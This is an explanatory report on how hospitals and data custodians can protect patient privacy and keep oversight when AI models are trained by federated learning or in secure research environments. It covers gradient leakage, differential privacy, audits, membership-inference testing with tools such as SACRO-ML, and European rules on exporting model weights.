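Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to improve predictions of which heart failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, concluded that the shared weights might allow someone to reconstruct private information from the other participant, though not easily. The project did not continue. Secure aggregation would have hidden each provider's update from a server, but the two providers could still have worked out each other's updates.

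Secure aggregation leaves the model's accuracy almost unchanged, but it requires extra communication and coordination. It also stops anyone from inspecting a single site's update for mistakes or sabotage.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one record, whatever method they use. The definition compares two data sets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ by one record. The training procedure $M$ contains random noise, so it could produce many different outputs from either of them. It is differentially private if, for every set $O$ of possible outputs,

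$$P[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in O] + \delta$$

and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped. The number $\varepsilon$, often called the privacy budget, limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and $\delta$ is a very small allowance for exceptions. Leaving $\delta$ aside, a budget of 0.1 means that one patient's record can make a result at most 1.1 times as likely. With a budget of 1 the factor is 2.7, and with a budget of 8 it is almost 3,000, which is a weak promise.

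The usual method first shrinks any record's gradient that exceeds a set length, then adds noise. In the earlier example, the patient's three gradients, (0.6, 1.0, 0.2), have a combined length of about 1.18, and shrinking them to a length of 1 gives (0.51, 0.85, 0.17). Dividing the first two by the third still gives 3 and 5, because all three shrank in proportion. If the hospital then adds random noise, say (−0.30, 0.40, 0.25), it sends (0.21, 1.25, 0.42), and the same division gives about 0.5 and 3.0. Shrinking the gradients limits how much noise the hospital needs to hide any one record.

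Each round of training uses up more of the privacy budget. The privacy guarantee applies to individual records, so a patient with ten scans gets weaker protection than a patient with one, unless the hospital treats all ten as a single record.

Noise reduces accuracy because it hides useful patterns as well as individual patients. Zhu and colleagues measured this using noise with no formal privacy guarantee. On a standard test with 100 kinds of image, a level of noise that reduced accuracy from 76.3% to 73.3% did not stop their attack. The next level they tried stopped it, but accuracy fell to 45.3%. Hatamizadeh and colleagues also found that adding noise to updates makes inversion less successful and the model less accurate.

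In medical imaging, privacy protection may reduce accuracy much less if the aim is only to prevent reconstruction. Ziller and colleagues (2024) found in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* that even a very large privacy budget could stop reconstruction attacks with a negligible loss of accuracy. A budget that large guarantees very little protection against membership inference, which tests whether a given record was in the training data. It might satisfy a hospital that mainly wants to prevent anyone from copying its scans, but it would not reassure a patient who wants to keep secret that their record is in an HIV clinic's data set.

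The effect of the noise also depends on the size of the site. The noise has to hide one record regardless of how many others there are, so it distorts an average over thousands of patients much less than an average over fifty. Huang and colleagues cite research that recommends very large batches, such as 4,096 records, for this reason. A small hospital or a registry for a rare disease may not have that many.

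Less demanding defences exist, but the evidence for them tends to come from tests against known attacks. Zhu and colleagues found that a site could defeat their attack by setting just over 20% of its gradients to zero, starting with the smallest. Two years later, Huang and colleagues could still recognise images after removing 90% of the gradients. They suggested that a site might have to remove 99.9%, which cut accuracy on their test from 93% to 84%. *Learning to Invert* (2022) warns more generally that a defence that stops existing attacks may fail against one designed to get around it.

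Other researchers have tried to protect the most revealing information without disturbing the rest. In *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning*, Jiang, Ma and Yang (2025) criticise earlier defences for obscuring gradients without identifying which gradients, or which parts of an image, are most exposed. Their own defence concentrates on sensitive areas of medical images.

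### How data protection authorities treat updates

European data protection authorities warn that a model update can pose a privacy risk even when the records stay at the hospital. In June 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, and Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) published *TechDispatch Federated Learning*. It describes federated learning as an application of compute-to-data and credits it with reducing both the sharing of personal data and the damage from a large breach. But it warns organisations not to assume that the updates or the finished model are anonymous.

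The EDPS and AEPD say that the data controller must assess the updates case by case. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, which will often be the hospital. They want the assessment to take place when the project begins and to cover the models that sites exchange during training as well as the final one. They accept that reconstructing training data is difficult and will work for only a fraction of it. Their suggested safeguards include secure aggregation, differential privacy and secure hardware that protects data while a program uses it. The paper is a technical report, not an official EDPS policy position.

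*Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), from the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, similarly recommends a "motivated intruder" test at each stage. The organisation considers whether someone determined to identify a patient could do so using the means available to everyone involved.

A hospital can use such an assessment as leverage. If its updates might contain personal data, it has a legal reason to demand larger batches, secure aggregation or added noise before it takes part, and to refuse if the developer won't agree. But the assessment can also end a project the hospital wanted, as happened in Sweden. Valadi and colleagues report that Swedish policy has since become more favourable to federated learning, provided organisations assess the risks properly.

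### What leakage does to the hospital's leverage

A reconstructed record is a copy outside the hospital's control, and a developer with enough of these copies could train another model without asking the hospital again. The experiments described here recovered single images, a few images from a batch, or batches of text, but none rebuilt a whole hospital's data set. For now, gradient inversion is therefore more likely to expose some patients than to give a developer a replacement for the hospital's archive. Text is the most likely exception, because a server that receives many small updates could recover many notes.

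The hospital also has to consider future attacks. A server can store every update it receives and try again when better methods appear, even after the hospital has left the federation.

Hospitals control some defences more than others. Secure aggregation needs the other sites and the server to run the same protocol, and the project lead often chooses the batch size and the number of training steps. A hospital can, however, add noise to its own updates before sending them, regardless of how the local training works. But if it adds enough noise to protect a small data set, its updates may contribute so little that the developer has no reason to keep the hospital in the federation.

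## Inspecting a model while it trains

A hospital in a federation receives the shared model in every round, so it can test the model on its own patients' data long before anyone uses it for treatment. Some set-ups prevent such testing to protect the developer's property, and others hide what the rest of the federation contributes.

### Who can see what

The table assumes that the developer runs the federation's server.

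| Set-up | What a custodian can see | What the developer can see | What no single party can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secure research environment | All the records, the logs, and any weights that the program saves unencrypted | The weights and records, or only the logs, depending on the custodian's rules | Nothing, because the custodian holds everything |
| Ordinary federated learning | Its own records and update, and the shared weights in every round | The shared weights and every site's update | The combined records |
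| Federated learning with secure aggregation | Its own records and update, and the shared weights in every round | The shared weights and the sum of the updates | The combined records, and the sites' updates side by side |
| Federated learning with encrypted weights | Its own records, and any test results the developer lets out | The shared weights, and every site's update unless the sites also use secure aggregation | The combined records |

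Sites in ordinary federated learning routinely test the shared model. *A performance analysis of VM-based Trusted Execution Environments for Confidential Federated Learning* (Casella, 2025) describes this process in OpenFL, an open-source framework. In each round, a site tests the shared model on local data, trains it, then tests the trained version. A hospital that takes part in 100 rounds therefore gets 100 scores for the shared model. It can also keep the weights and run more careful tests. Secure aggregation doesn't prevent this, because it hides only the updates on their way to the server.

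Developers may dislike this openness, since a hospital that can test the weights can also copy them. One remedy is a trusted execution environment, a locked area of a processor that keeps a program and its data encrypted in memory. (It is unrelated to a trusted research environment.) Normally, whoever runs a machine can read the weights of a model running on it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that protected hardware lets the operator run a program without being able to read or alter it. The paper assumes the operator is a cloud company. If the machine is in a hospital, however, the hospital is the operator, so it cannot inspect the model it is helping to train.

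The hospital could still ask the developer to build a test function into the protected program that takes patients' records and returns predictions. But then the developer decides which tests the hospital can run, and the hospital can't examine the weights or try the model with its own software.

### Federation opacity

Each hospital sees only its own records and the developer sees none, so a hospital that can read the model's weights still can't read most of the data behind them. *Federation Opacity and the Promise of Federated Learning in Healthcare* (Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem "federation opacity", meaning that the people with a stake in a model can't access, analyse or curate its training data. Their earlier version of the argument, *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (2025), uses "double black box" for the combination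 of this problem and a more familiar one, that nobody can follow how a deep learning model reaches a particular answer.

They argue that this matters because many faults in a model start in its data. Dentistry alone uses more than 100 models of CT scanner, and their images differ in contrast, noise and sharpness. One hospital may have a first-year resident label its scans, while another has several experienced people agree on each label. A developer who held all the scans could look for such differences and correct them. In a federation, the developer can't do this or check whether the combined data includes enough younger women, and can't easily spot tampering with the records at one site.

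Hatherley and colleagues also worry that if one hospital's poor data leads the model to harm patients elsewhere, nobody may be able to trace the fault to that hospital. Other hospitals would then have less reason to take care with their own data, and the developer might have to redesign the model and withdraw it from every site.

The argument is sound for the records themselves, but Hatherley and colleagues overstate it when they write that studies of federated learning in healthcare cannot provide any information about the training data. A hospital can publish counts of its patients by age, sex and diagnosis without releasing a record, as long as the groups are large enough to avoid identifying anyone. In ordinary federated learning, the server also receives each hospital's update separately, so its operator can leave one hospital out of the average and test whether the model improves.

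Even without a federation, developers may be unable to see their training data. Entrants to the Digital Mammography Challenge never saw the images they trained on, but the organisers could have investigated a fault because they held the whole set, which nobody in a federation does.

### Swarm learning and the reply from governance

In *Does Swarm Learning Solve Federation Opacity?*, Bak, Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues (2026) ask whether decentralising further would help. Swarm learning has no permanent server. The hospitals exchange updates directly, and in each round the software picks one hospital as a temporary leader to combine the updates and send out the result. A shared ledger, which no participant can secretly alter, records who took part, when they submitted updates and whether they followed the agreed protocol. In 2021, some of the same researchers used the method to train classifiers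 for COVID-19, tuberculosis and leukaemia that outperformed those trained at a single site.

The ledger helps with accountability because it shows which hospitals contributed to a given version of the model. But Bak and colleagues, nearly all of whom take part in a swarm learning project, accept that it doesn't show whether an update or the data behind it was good. It also doesn't settle who should investigate a harm or expel a hospital. They want the members to agree on these matters before training starts, and to set standards for labelling, representativeness and quality control. Each hospital would then check its own data against the standards.

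This gives a hospital a say over data it can't see, which the technology alone doesn't provide. But each hospital assesses the quality of its own records, and the others have to trust that assessment unless the agreement also lets an outside auditor into every site.

### Faulty updates that the server can't see

Secure aggregation makes a federated model even harder to inspect while it trains. Suppose three hospitals of equal size send updates of 1.0, 1.2 and −5.0 for the same weight. In ordinary federated learning, the server's operator can see that −5.0 is out of line and ask the hospital about it, or use the median, 1.0, instead of the average so that one extreme value has little effect. Under secure aggregation, the operator sees only the total, −2.8, and can't tell whether one hospital sent an extreme value or all three sent about −0.93.

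The federation could look for the hospital responsible by repeating the round, leaving out a different hospital each time. Without the third hospital, the total is 2.2. But subtracting 2.2 from the full total of −2.8 gives −5.0, the third hospital's update, which secure aggregation was meant to hide.

*zkFL-Health* (2025), a proposal for hospital federations, describes this as a conflict between privacy and integrity. It would combine the updates inside protected hardware so that the server's operator can't read them. A program in that hardware could also compare the updates and discard extreme ones before adding up the rest.

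Such a filter may discard a hospital's update that is unusual because its patients are unusual. If the hospital treats most of the region's sickle cell disease, for example, discarding its update would make the model worse for those patients. Hatherley and colleagues point out that averaging already gives such a hospital little influence. The filter may also let through updates from a hospital that has underdiagnosed heart attacks in women for years, because those updates can look ordinary.

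The other hospitals still receive the shared weights, so they can tell that the model has become worse, but not who caused it.

### A local acceptance test

To test whether the model works for its own patients, a hospital can keep the records of some patients with known diagnoses out of training. It then runs the model on those records and compares the results with the diagnoses. For a model that detects cancer, an important measure is sensitivity, the share of real cancers that the model finds. The hospital also has to count false alarms, because a model that flags everyone would find every cancer.

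A small test gives only a rough estimate. If $p$ is the measured sensitivity and $n$ is the number of patients who have the disease, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Suppose the model finds 36 of 40 cancers, a sensitivity of 90%. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 40) = 0.093, or about 9 percentage points, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be from 81% to 99%. If the model finds 360 of 400, the margin falls to about 3 points. Ten times as many cases make the estimate only about three times as precise, because the margin shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of cases.

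The formula is also slightly too optimistic for small samples with high scores. A better method, the Wilson interval, puts the range for 36 out of 40 at 77% to 96%.

The difficulty is getting enough cases. If one patient in 100 has the disease, a hospital needs records from about 4,000 patients to get 40 cases and about 40,000 to get 400. Looking at a particular group makes the problem worse. If eight of the 40 cases are in younger women and the model finds six of them, the Wilson interval for its detection rate in that group runs from 41% to 93%. The hospital can't tell whether the model is worse at detecting the disease in younger women or missed two cases by chance.

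The hospital also needs a pass mark. Suppose it accepts any model that finds at least 34 of the 40 cancers (85%). A good model with a true sensitivity of 90% would fail this test about 10% of the time, and a poor one with a true sensitivity of 75% would pass about as often. With 400 cancer cases and the same 85% mark, both mistakes become very rare.

A hospital that tests the model in every round should decide beforehand which round's result will count. Otherwise a weak model has many chances to pass by luck, and a developer who picks the best-scoring round will overstate how good the model is.

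Hospitals can measure a model's performance more precisely by combining their test cases, since ten hospitals with 40 cases each have 400 in total. But a good overall score can hide a bad one at a single site. *Training, Evaluation, and Model Management*, a guide from Singapore's government, therefore recommends reporting results for each participant and, where the rules permit, for each relevant group of patients. It also warns that scores for very small groups can reveal information about the people in them.

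Even a large test covers only the patients and tasks the hospital includes. A hospital that treats only adults won't find out how the model performs on children. A language model that summarises discharge letters well may still give dangerous advice about doses. Someone who tampers with the training can make a model misbehave only when an image contains a particular mark, and the hospital's ordinary scans won't contain that mark. The hospital needs separate privacy tests to find out whether the model has memorised records. The developer may also continue training after the hospital's last test, so the results may not apply to the final model.

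### Checking which program ran

A hospital may also want evidence that the developer or the other sites ran the program they promised. Protected hardware can provide this through attestation, in which a chip reports what software it has loaded.

The report relies on a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of a file. According to *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025), the report typically contains a hash of the running code and a signature made with a key that the chip's manufacturer endorses. In the federated system for agriculture that *Private Computation Space* (2026) describes, the hardware measures the operating system's core, the start-up settings and the program on the server. The participant checks the signature, then compares the measurement with a reference hash of the compiled open-source program. If both checks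 pass, the participant knows that a genuine chip loaded exactly that program, and can send its data or update.

This makes code review far more useful, because a hospital can confirm that the program that started was built from the code it approved. It doesn't help if nobody read the code or if the reviewers missed a fault. The hospital must also trust the manufacturer. A measurement taken at launch wouldn't reveal an attack that takes over the program later.

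*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) deals with such attacks by recording what the training program does as it runs at each site. Its experiments used Raspberry Pi computers and attacks that replaced the normal training routine with a malicious one. The recording slowed training moderately. In a hospital federation, this kind of check could expose a tampered training program even when secure aggregation hides the updates, but it wouldn't expose a hospital that ran the right program on badly labelled scans.

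Protected hardware used to be very slow for large models. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025), Lee, Wang and colleagues trained models on four graphics processors (GPUs), which had to encrypt every message they exchanged. Each training step took 8.68 times as long on average as without the protection. Sending fewer, larger messages reduced the slowdown a great deal. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, measured a much smaller slowdown on eight newer GPUs. The two studies divided the work between the GPUs differently, so the improvement doesn't come from the hardware alone. Asad and Grunseid didn't time the attestation or test whether the protection withstands attack.

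### Auditing and proving the training

Attestation shows that a program started. Other methods produce evidence about the training steps themselves, and some of them don't need special hardware.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, have the trainer record every step and regularly save the complete state of the training. The trainer then seals the records with hashes, so that later changes would show. Only after that does an auditor pick some steps at random, rerun them from the saved states and compare the results. If $k$ of $N$ steps are false and the auditor picks $s$ of them, the chance of picking at least one false step is

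$$1 - \frac{\binom{N-k}{s}}{\binom{N}{s}}$$

With 200 steps, 5 of them false, an auditor who picks 10 at random has a 23% chance of finding a false one, and needs to pick 74 for a 90% chance. Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by focusing on steps with unusual figures. Their method needed 19 picks when the trainer had secretly changed the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. But when the trainer had skipped updates, it did worse than random choice in two runs out of three and needed 92 picks.

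The auditor must see the saved states and the data for the chosen steps. This is straightforward for a custodian with a single secure research environment, because the custodian already holds the data. In a federation, one hospital would have to show its records to another, or the hospitals would have to find an auditor they would all admit.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a way to check what data a trainer used, a question that matters more directly to custodians. The system attaches a signed record to each training step, reruns a few steps as a check, and lets a verifier ask whether a particular sample was in the training data. A hospital could use this record to check that a job approved for scans didn't also use psychiatric notes. However, guarding against a trainer who falsely claims to have left something out requires access to the training data as well as the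 model. The fast version also assumes that the trainer can't break into a disguised program running on the trainer's own machine, which is a weaker basis for trust than a mathematical proof.

A zero-knowledge proof offers stronger evidence. It shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers in it, so a developer could prove how it trained a model while keeping the weights and data secret. However, producing these proofs takes a lot of computation. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) cites an early system that took 16.7 seconds to prove a 1.5-second calculation for a small network that reads handwritten digits. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that proving a single training step takes about 15 minutes for VGG-11, a larger image network.

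*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the work by leaving a large language model fixed and training only a small add-on. Even at its faster rate, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about 47 hours. A laptop can check the finished proof in less than a fifth of a second, so the trainer does nearly all the computation.

A proof can also cover only one property of the training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that a trainer shrank each record's gradient and added the promised noise, as differential privacy requires. A hospital could give such a proof to a data protection authority. But Liang and colleagues report that these proofs can take around 100 hours even for a standard set of tiny images.

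| Work | What it tested | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Casella | Protected processors, with small image models at three sites | At most 1.5 times the running time |
| Lee and colleagues | Four protected GPUs, with the language model GPT-2-XL | 41.6 times the running time, or 3.03 times after tuning |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight newer protected GPUs, with models of about 41 and 43 billion parameters | 10% to 13% more time, or 24% with a more compact number format |
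| Xia and colleagues | Recording the training of a 7-billion-parameter language model for later audit | 13% to 50% more time, before the audit itself |
| Liu and Sharma | Recording data use for a 2-billion-parameter language model | At most 1.19 times the running time |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Proving each step of training a small add-on | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step |

Protected hardware and recording are now cheap enough for a hospital to demand them in some projects, while a full proof of training is still too expensive for most large models. But these methods all check only how the developer trained the model, so a model trained on very few scans of younger women could pass every audit and still miss their tumours. Xia and colleagues explicitly leave harmful data that the trainer has declared out of scope, and they note that a successful audit doesn't establish the quality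 of the final model.

### Testing a model the hospital can't see

Liang and colleagues have the developer prove a model's score instead of its training history. The developer and the auditor first agree on what to measure. The developer then commits to the weights by publishing a value that fixes them without revealing them. The auditor chooses the test questions only after this commitment, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer then runs the model and proves that the committed weights achieved the stated score.

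This could give a hospital back some of the ability to test the model that it loses when the developer encrypts the weights. The proofs took 41 to 59 seconds for language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, however long the model had trained. These times cover the main operations in the model, not a complete run of the protocol. The proof applies to a copy of the model with rounded weights, which may not behave exactly like the original.

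The larger drawback for a hospital is that the developer has to see the test questions to run them. Testing the model on real patients' notes would mean sending those notes to the developer, which compute-to-data is supposed to avoid. The hospital could write artificial notes instead, but it would then learn less about how the model performs on its own patients' notes.

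## Checking a trained model before it leaves

A hospital that trains a model inside its own secure research environment has the most power over the model when the developer asks to take it out. The hospital still holds the only copy of the weights, and it has more evidence than when it approved the training job, because it now has the finished model, the records used to train it and other records to test it on.

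The hospital's power over the model lasts only until the first download. It can't recall the weights if somebody later invents a better attack on them, so before releasing them it has to judge future risks as well as present ones.

British trusted research environments have often avoided this judgement by not letting models leave. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) cites an interview study which found that researchers could train models in these environments but couldn't export them, and that the environments lacked the knowledge and tools to check models for leaks.

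### Rules made for tables

Output checks were developed for tables and regression results. In a table, the checker makes sure that every cell counts a minimum number of people, because a cell counting one person describes that person. The checker also looks for zeros, because a table showing that no patient on a ward tested negative reveals every patient's result. For a regression, the usual rule is that the records must outnumber the model's parameters by at least ten.

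Preen and Smith (2025), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, examine how these rules would apply to trained models. The minimum count applies well to a decision tree, which uses a series of questions to sort patients into final groups called leaves. A leaf is much like a cell in a table, and a checker who has the training data can count the patients in it. A neural network has no leaves, so the nearest equivalent is to count, for each training record, how many others get the same output.

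The other two rules fit less well. A network with a million weights would need more than a million patients to satisfy the regression rule, even if no one could extract a record from the network. The rule about zeros becomes a limit on confidence, so the model should never give any outcome a probability below the minimum count divided by the number of training records. With a minimum of 10 and 5,000 records, the lowest allowed probability is 0.2%. A model that gives a healthy patient a 0.1% probability of cancer would therefore fail. Preen and Smith accept that this may look too strict.

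A checker can read a table of 20 cells but would learn nothing from reading a million weights. Lehväslaiho, Lodenius and colleagues (2025), in *M7.4 Draft technical, functional and security specifications of Secure Processing Environments*, say that checking exports for anonymity ranges from straightforward to "outright impossible". An authority that tried to review everything would need experts in every field of health research. Lehväslaiho and colleagues preferred to train researchers, give them automated feedback and keep a copy of every export in case suspicions arise later. A copy of an exported model would help investigators establish what had leaked, but the developer would already have the weights.

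### Membership inference and the trouble with averages

Nobody can read a model's weights and tell what training data it might leak, so a checker has to attack the model and look for leaks. The most common test is membership inference, in which the checker tries to determine whether a given person's record was in the training data. It works because models tend to do a little better on records they were trained on.

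One of the strongest versions is the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA. The attacker trains many stand-ins for the real model, called shadow models, some with the patient's record and some without it. The attacker then compares the real model's error on that record with the errors of both groups:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{p(\text{error} \mid \text{record used in training})}{p(\text{error} \mid \text{record not used})}$$

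Suppose the shadow models that trained on a patient's record usually give the correct diagnosis a probability of about 95%, and the others about 60%. If the real model gives it 94%, the ratio is high and the patient was probably in the data. For most patients the two groups hardly differ, and the attacker learns almost nothing. Patients with a rare combination of conditions are more exposed, because a model may have had only one record to learn that combination from.

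An attack of this kind can therefore look harmless on average while exposing a few people almost with certainty. Take 10,000 members of the training data and 10,000 non-members. An attack identifies 2% of the members and wrongly accuses 0.1% of the non-members. That makes 200 correct accusations and 10 false ones, so about 95% of its accusations are correct. Its balanced accuracy is the average of the share of members it identifies and the share of non-members it clears:

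$$\frac{2\% + 99.9\%}{2} \approx 51\%$$

Random guessing would score 50%. A different attack might correctly flag 51% of the members and wrongly flag 49% of the non-members, which also gives a balanced accuracy of 51%. But its 5,100 correct flags would be mixed with 4,900 false ones, so nobody could rely on any of them. A checker who sees only the balanced accuracy can't tell the two attacks apart.

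Smith and colleagues criticise research on model privacy for concentrating on averages, whereas output checkers are used to considering the risk in each cell of a table. A better measure is the share of people in the training data whom an attack correctly identifies while wrongly flagging very few people who aren't in it.

Even the 95% depends on who is being tested. If the attacker tests the same 10,000 members mixed in with a million non-members, the attacker wrongly identifies 1,000 non-members as members, and only one identification in six is correct. The risk is greatest when the attacker already has a short list, such as the patients of one clinic.

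### The SACRO-ML tools

SACRO-ML is a free software package that Smith and colleagues built to help secure research environments check models. The name comes from a British project on the semi-automatic checking of research outputs. The package has one part for use before and during training and another for use afterwards.

The first part, SafeModel, provides modified versions of common programs for training models, including decision trees, random forests and neural networks. The custodian sets limits in a file that researchers can read but not change. For example, the custodian might require at least 20 patients in every leaf or cap the privacy budget for differential privacy. If a researcher picks a risky setting, the program warns them before they spend money on training. Default settings are often risky, and one widely used program allows a leaf with a single patient by default.

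SafeModel also checks for a simple form of cheating. A researcher could train a tree with one patient per leaf, then change the recorded setting to 20 without retraining the tree. The program detects the mismatch and runs attacks on the model.

The second part, Attacks, tests the finished model. It includes LiRA and a harsher version of membership inference that gives the attacker more help than any real attacker would have: the model's outputs for records already marked as members and non-members. The aim is to estimate the worst case, since the custodian can't control which attacks people will try after release. However, these attacks use only the model's outputs. Someone who receives the weights can also examine the calculations inside the model, so a future attack might do better.

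Another test looks for memorisation, where a model retains details of particular records as well as general patterns. The attacker has a patient's record with one value missing and tries every possible value to see which makes the model most confident. A correct guess doesn't prove that the model memorised anything. A model may guess that a patient with lung disease smokes because many such patients do. The test therefore compares records used in training with records kept out of it:

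$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{\text{share of training records guessed correctly}}{\text{share of other records guessed correctly}}$$

If the attack recovers smoking status for 12% of the training records and 8% of other records, the ratio is 1.5, and the model reveals more about the patients it was trained on than general patterns can explain. Any ratio above 1 counts as a leak, but the custodian has to decide how much it matters. It might accept a ratio of 1.1 for smoking but refuse the same ratio for HIV status.

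When the researcher asks to take the model out, SACRO-ML generates a report that summarises the attack results in plain terms for the reviewer. The reviewer still decides whether the model can leave, but doesn't have to know how to run the attacks.

### How well cheap checks find risky models

LiRA takes a lot of computation because it needs so many shadow models. Preen and Smith tested whether checks that need less computation could filter out risky models first. They used six data sets, including records of 1,776 intensive-care patients, 1,177 patients with heart failure, 583 people tested for liver disease in India, and 5,000 artificial records based on English emergency visits. They trained decision trees and two kinds of model that combine many trees (random forests and XGBoost). Varying the settings gave about 73,600 combinations of data, method and settings. They ran the attack on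 10 random splits of the data for each combination, with 100 shadow models each time.

Settings that were risky on one data set tended to be risky on the others. Preen and Smith used the first intensive-care data set to derive simple rules to identify the riskiest 20% of settings, then tested them on the other five. The rules classified 91% of settings correctly for decision trees, 95% for random forests and 94% for XGBoost. These figures make the rules look somewhat better than they are, because calling every setting safe would be right 80% of the time. A more useful measure is the share of risky settings the rules caught, which was between 78% and 98%, depending on the data and the method. The riskiest settings mostly produced deep trees with very few patients in each leaf, or large collections of trees.

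Avoiding those settings reduced accuracy only slightly. For random forests on one data set, it lowered the models' best score by 0.005 and the attack's score by 0.13, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A custodian can therefore reasonably ask a developer who wants a risky setting to show why the model needs it.

Preen and Smith then checked the finished models against the adapted table rules. Nearly all the models that broke the full set of rules were vulnerable to LiRA, but so were many that broke none of them. A checker can therefore use these rules to reject a model quickly, but not to declare one safe.

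The study also shows how hard it is to measure the risk to a few people in a small data set. In most cases LiRA's successes at low false-alarm rates were too few to rule out luck. Only 451 of the combinations gave a statistically significant result at one such rate, and 97 at a lower one. The lack of significant results in the other cases is weak evidence of safety. The liver data set has only 583 people, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% allows less than one false alarm. If an attack labels three people as members and is right about all three, guessing would do as well about one time in eight. A hospital with a few hundred records may be unable to tell whether its model exposes a few of them.

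All of these models work on tables of data. A language model trained on doctors' notes can also repeat passages of text. To test for this, a hospital could give the model the first half of a note and compare its continuation with the real second half, then do the same with notes kept out of training. Only the custodian is likely to have both sets of notes. But most hospitals could not afford to train 100 shadow copies of a large language model.

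### The European export rule

European law gives the decision on release to the health data access body, which also grants permits. *D7.4 Technical specification for Health Data Access Bodies* (Lehväslaiho, Lodenius and colleagues, 2026) explains that Article 73 of the European Health Data Space Regulation allows a developer to download only non-personal data, including properly anonymised data, from the environment. The access body must review each download to make sure of this.

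The guidance for developers and the guidance for access bodies seem to differ on whether a model can pass. Schlünder, Bodi and colleagues (2025), in *D7.1 Guideline on how to use data in a secure processing environment*, tell developers that they may export only anonymised, aggregated results in a statistical format. A table of averages fits that description. Model weights might count as aggregated because each one depends on many records, but an access body that read the phrase strictly could refuse every model.

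In a later guideline, *D7.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies*, Brinkmann, Augello and colleagues (2026) assume that models can leave the environment. They make the developer responsible for reducing the privacy risk and give the access body final responsibility for making sure that no personal data leaks. They distinguish between leaks from the model itself and leaks through its output, such as artificial patient records. They acknowledge that large models can be difficult to assess directly. Where an assessment isn't feasible, they want the developer to train on anonymised data or use a method such as differential privacy. The developer can first train an ordinary model inside the environment and compare it with the protected one to see how much the protection reduces accuracy.

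If nobody can show that a large model is safe, the developer has to train it in a way that limits leaks from the start. A developer who leaves this until the export request may have to train the model again.

Both guidelines are non-binding, and the Commission has not yet set the detailed requirements for secure environments. TEHDAS2, the project that produced the guidelines, lists the need for more uniform privacy criteria as an open challenge. Until the criteria are more uniform, an access body in one country might release a model that an access body in another would refuse to release.

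### Whether weights are personal data

The export rule depends on whether the trained model is anonymous, which data protection law decides case by case. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, issued Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. The board did not accept that a model is anonymous simply because it consists of numbers. The Law Society of Ireland's *Two can keep a secret* summarises the board's test for anonymity. Nobody using reasonable means should be able to extract personal data about people in the training data from the model, and the model's answers to queries should not relate to those people.

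The opinion also calls for thorough testing. Fox Rothschild's *How anonymous is your AI model* (2024) lists the attacks that the tests should cover: membership and attribute inference, exfiltration, repetition of training data, model inversion and reconstruction. Smith and colleagues describe only membership and attribute inference attacks in SACRO-ML, so a good SACRO-ML report would not be enough to show that a model is anonymous.

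In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice decided in *EDPS v SRB* that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another (Joshi, Brookes and Young, 2026, *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines*). The case concerned pseudonymised data, not a model. If the same reasoning applies to a model's weights, they could be personal data for the hospital, which can compare them with its patients' records, and anonymous for a developer who doesn't have those records.

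The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) take up the ruling. They are a draft, and Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) gives 30 October 2026 as the end of the consultation. They concern data in general, but several points would matter for a model:

- The chance of identifying someone need not be zero, but it must be insignificant.
- A data set is anonymous only if this holds for every person in it. By that standard, an attack that reliably exposes 200 people out of 10,000 is a serious problem, however low its average accuracy.
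- If the recipient is likely to pass the data to someone who could identify people, it counts as personal data for the recipient too. Giving weights to one developer may therefore be lawful when posting them online is not.
- A contract that forbids attacks can only supplement technical protection. A legal ban counts for more, provided that it actually restrains the people concerned.
- Data that was once anonymous can become personal again as methods improve.

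The board's recommendation to reassess anonymised data from time to time is awkward for anyone who releases weights. A hospital that has kept a copy of the model can test it again, but if the model fails, only a contract or the law could make the developer stop using the other copies.

For now, this uncertainty gives the access body more grounds to refuse to release a model. It must make sure that no personal data leaves, and it can object that a developer's tests don't prove this. The hospital whose records trained the model does not get the same power.

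### Release the weights, answer queries or publish findings

A custodian has other choices besides releasing a model and refusing it.

| Choice | What leaves | Main privacy risk | What the custodian can do later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the weights | The whole model | Anyone with a copy can attack it without limit | Rely on contracts and the law |
| Keep the model and answer queries | Predictions or generated text | Repeated queries can reveal membership or memorised records | Limit queries, test the model again, change it or switch it off |
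| Publish findings only | Scores, tables and conclusions | Small groups in the tables | Keep or delete the model |

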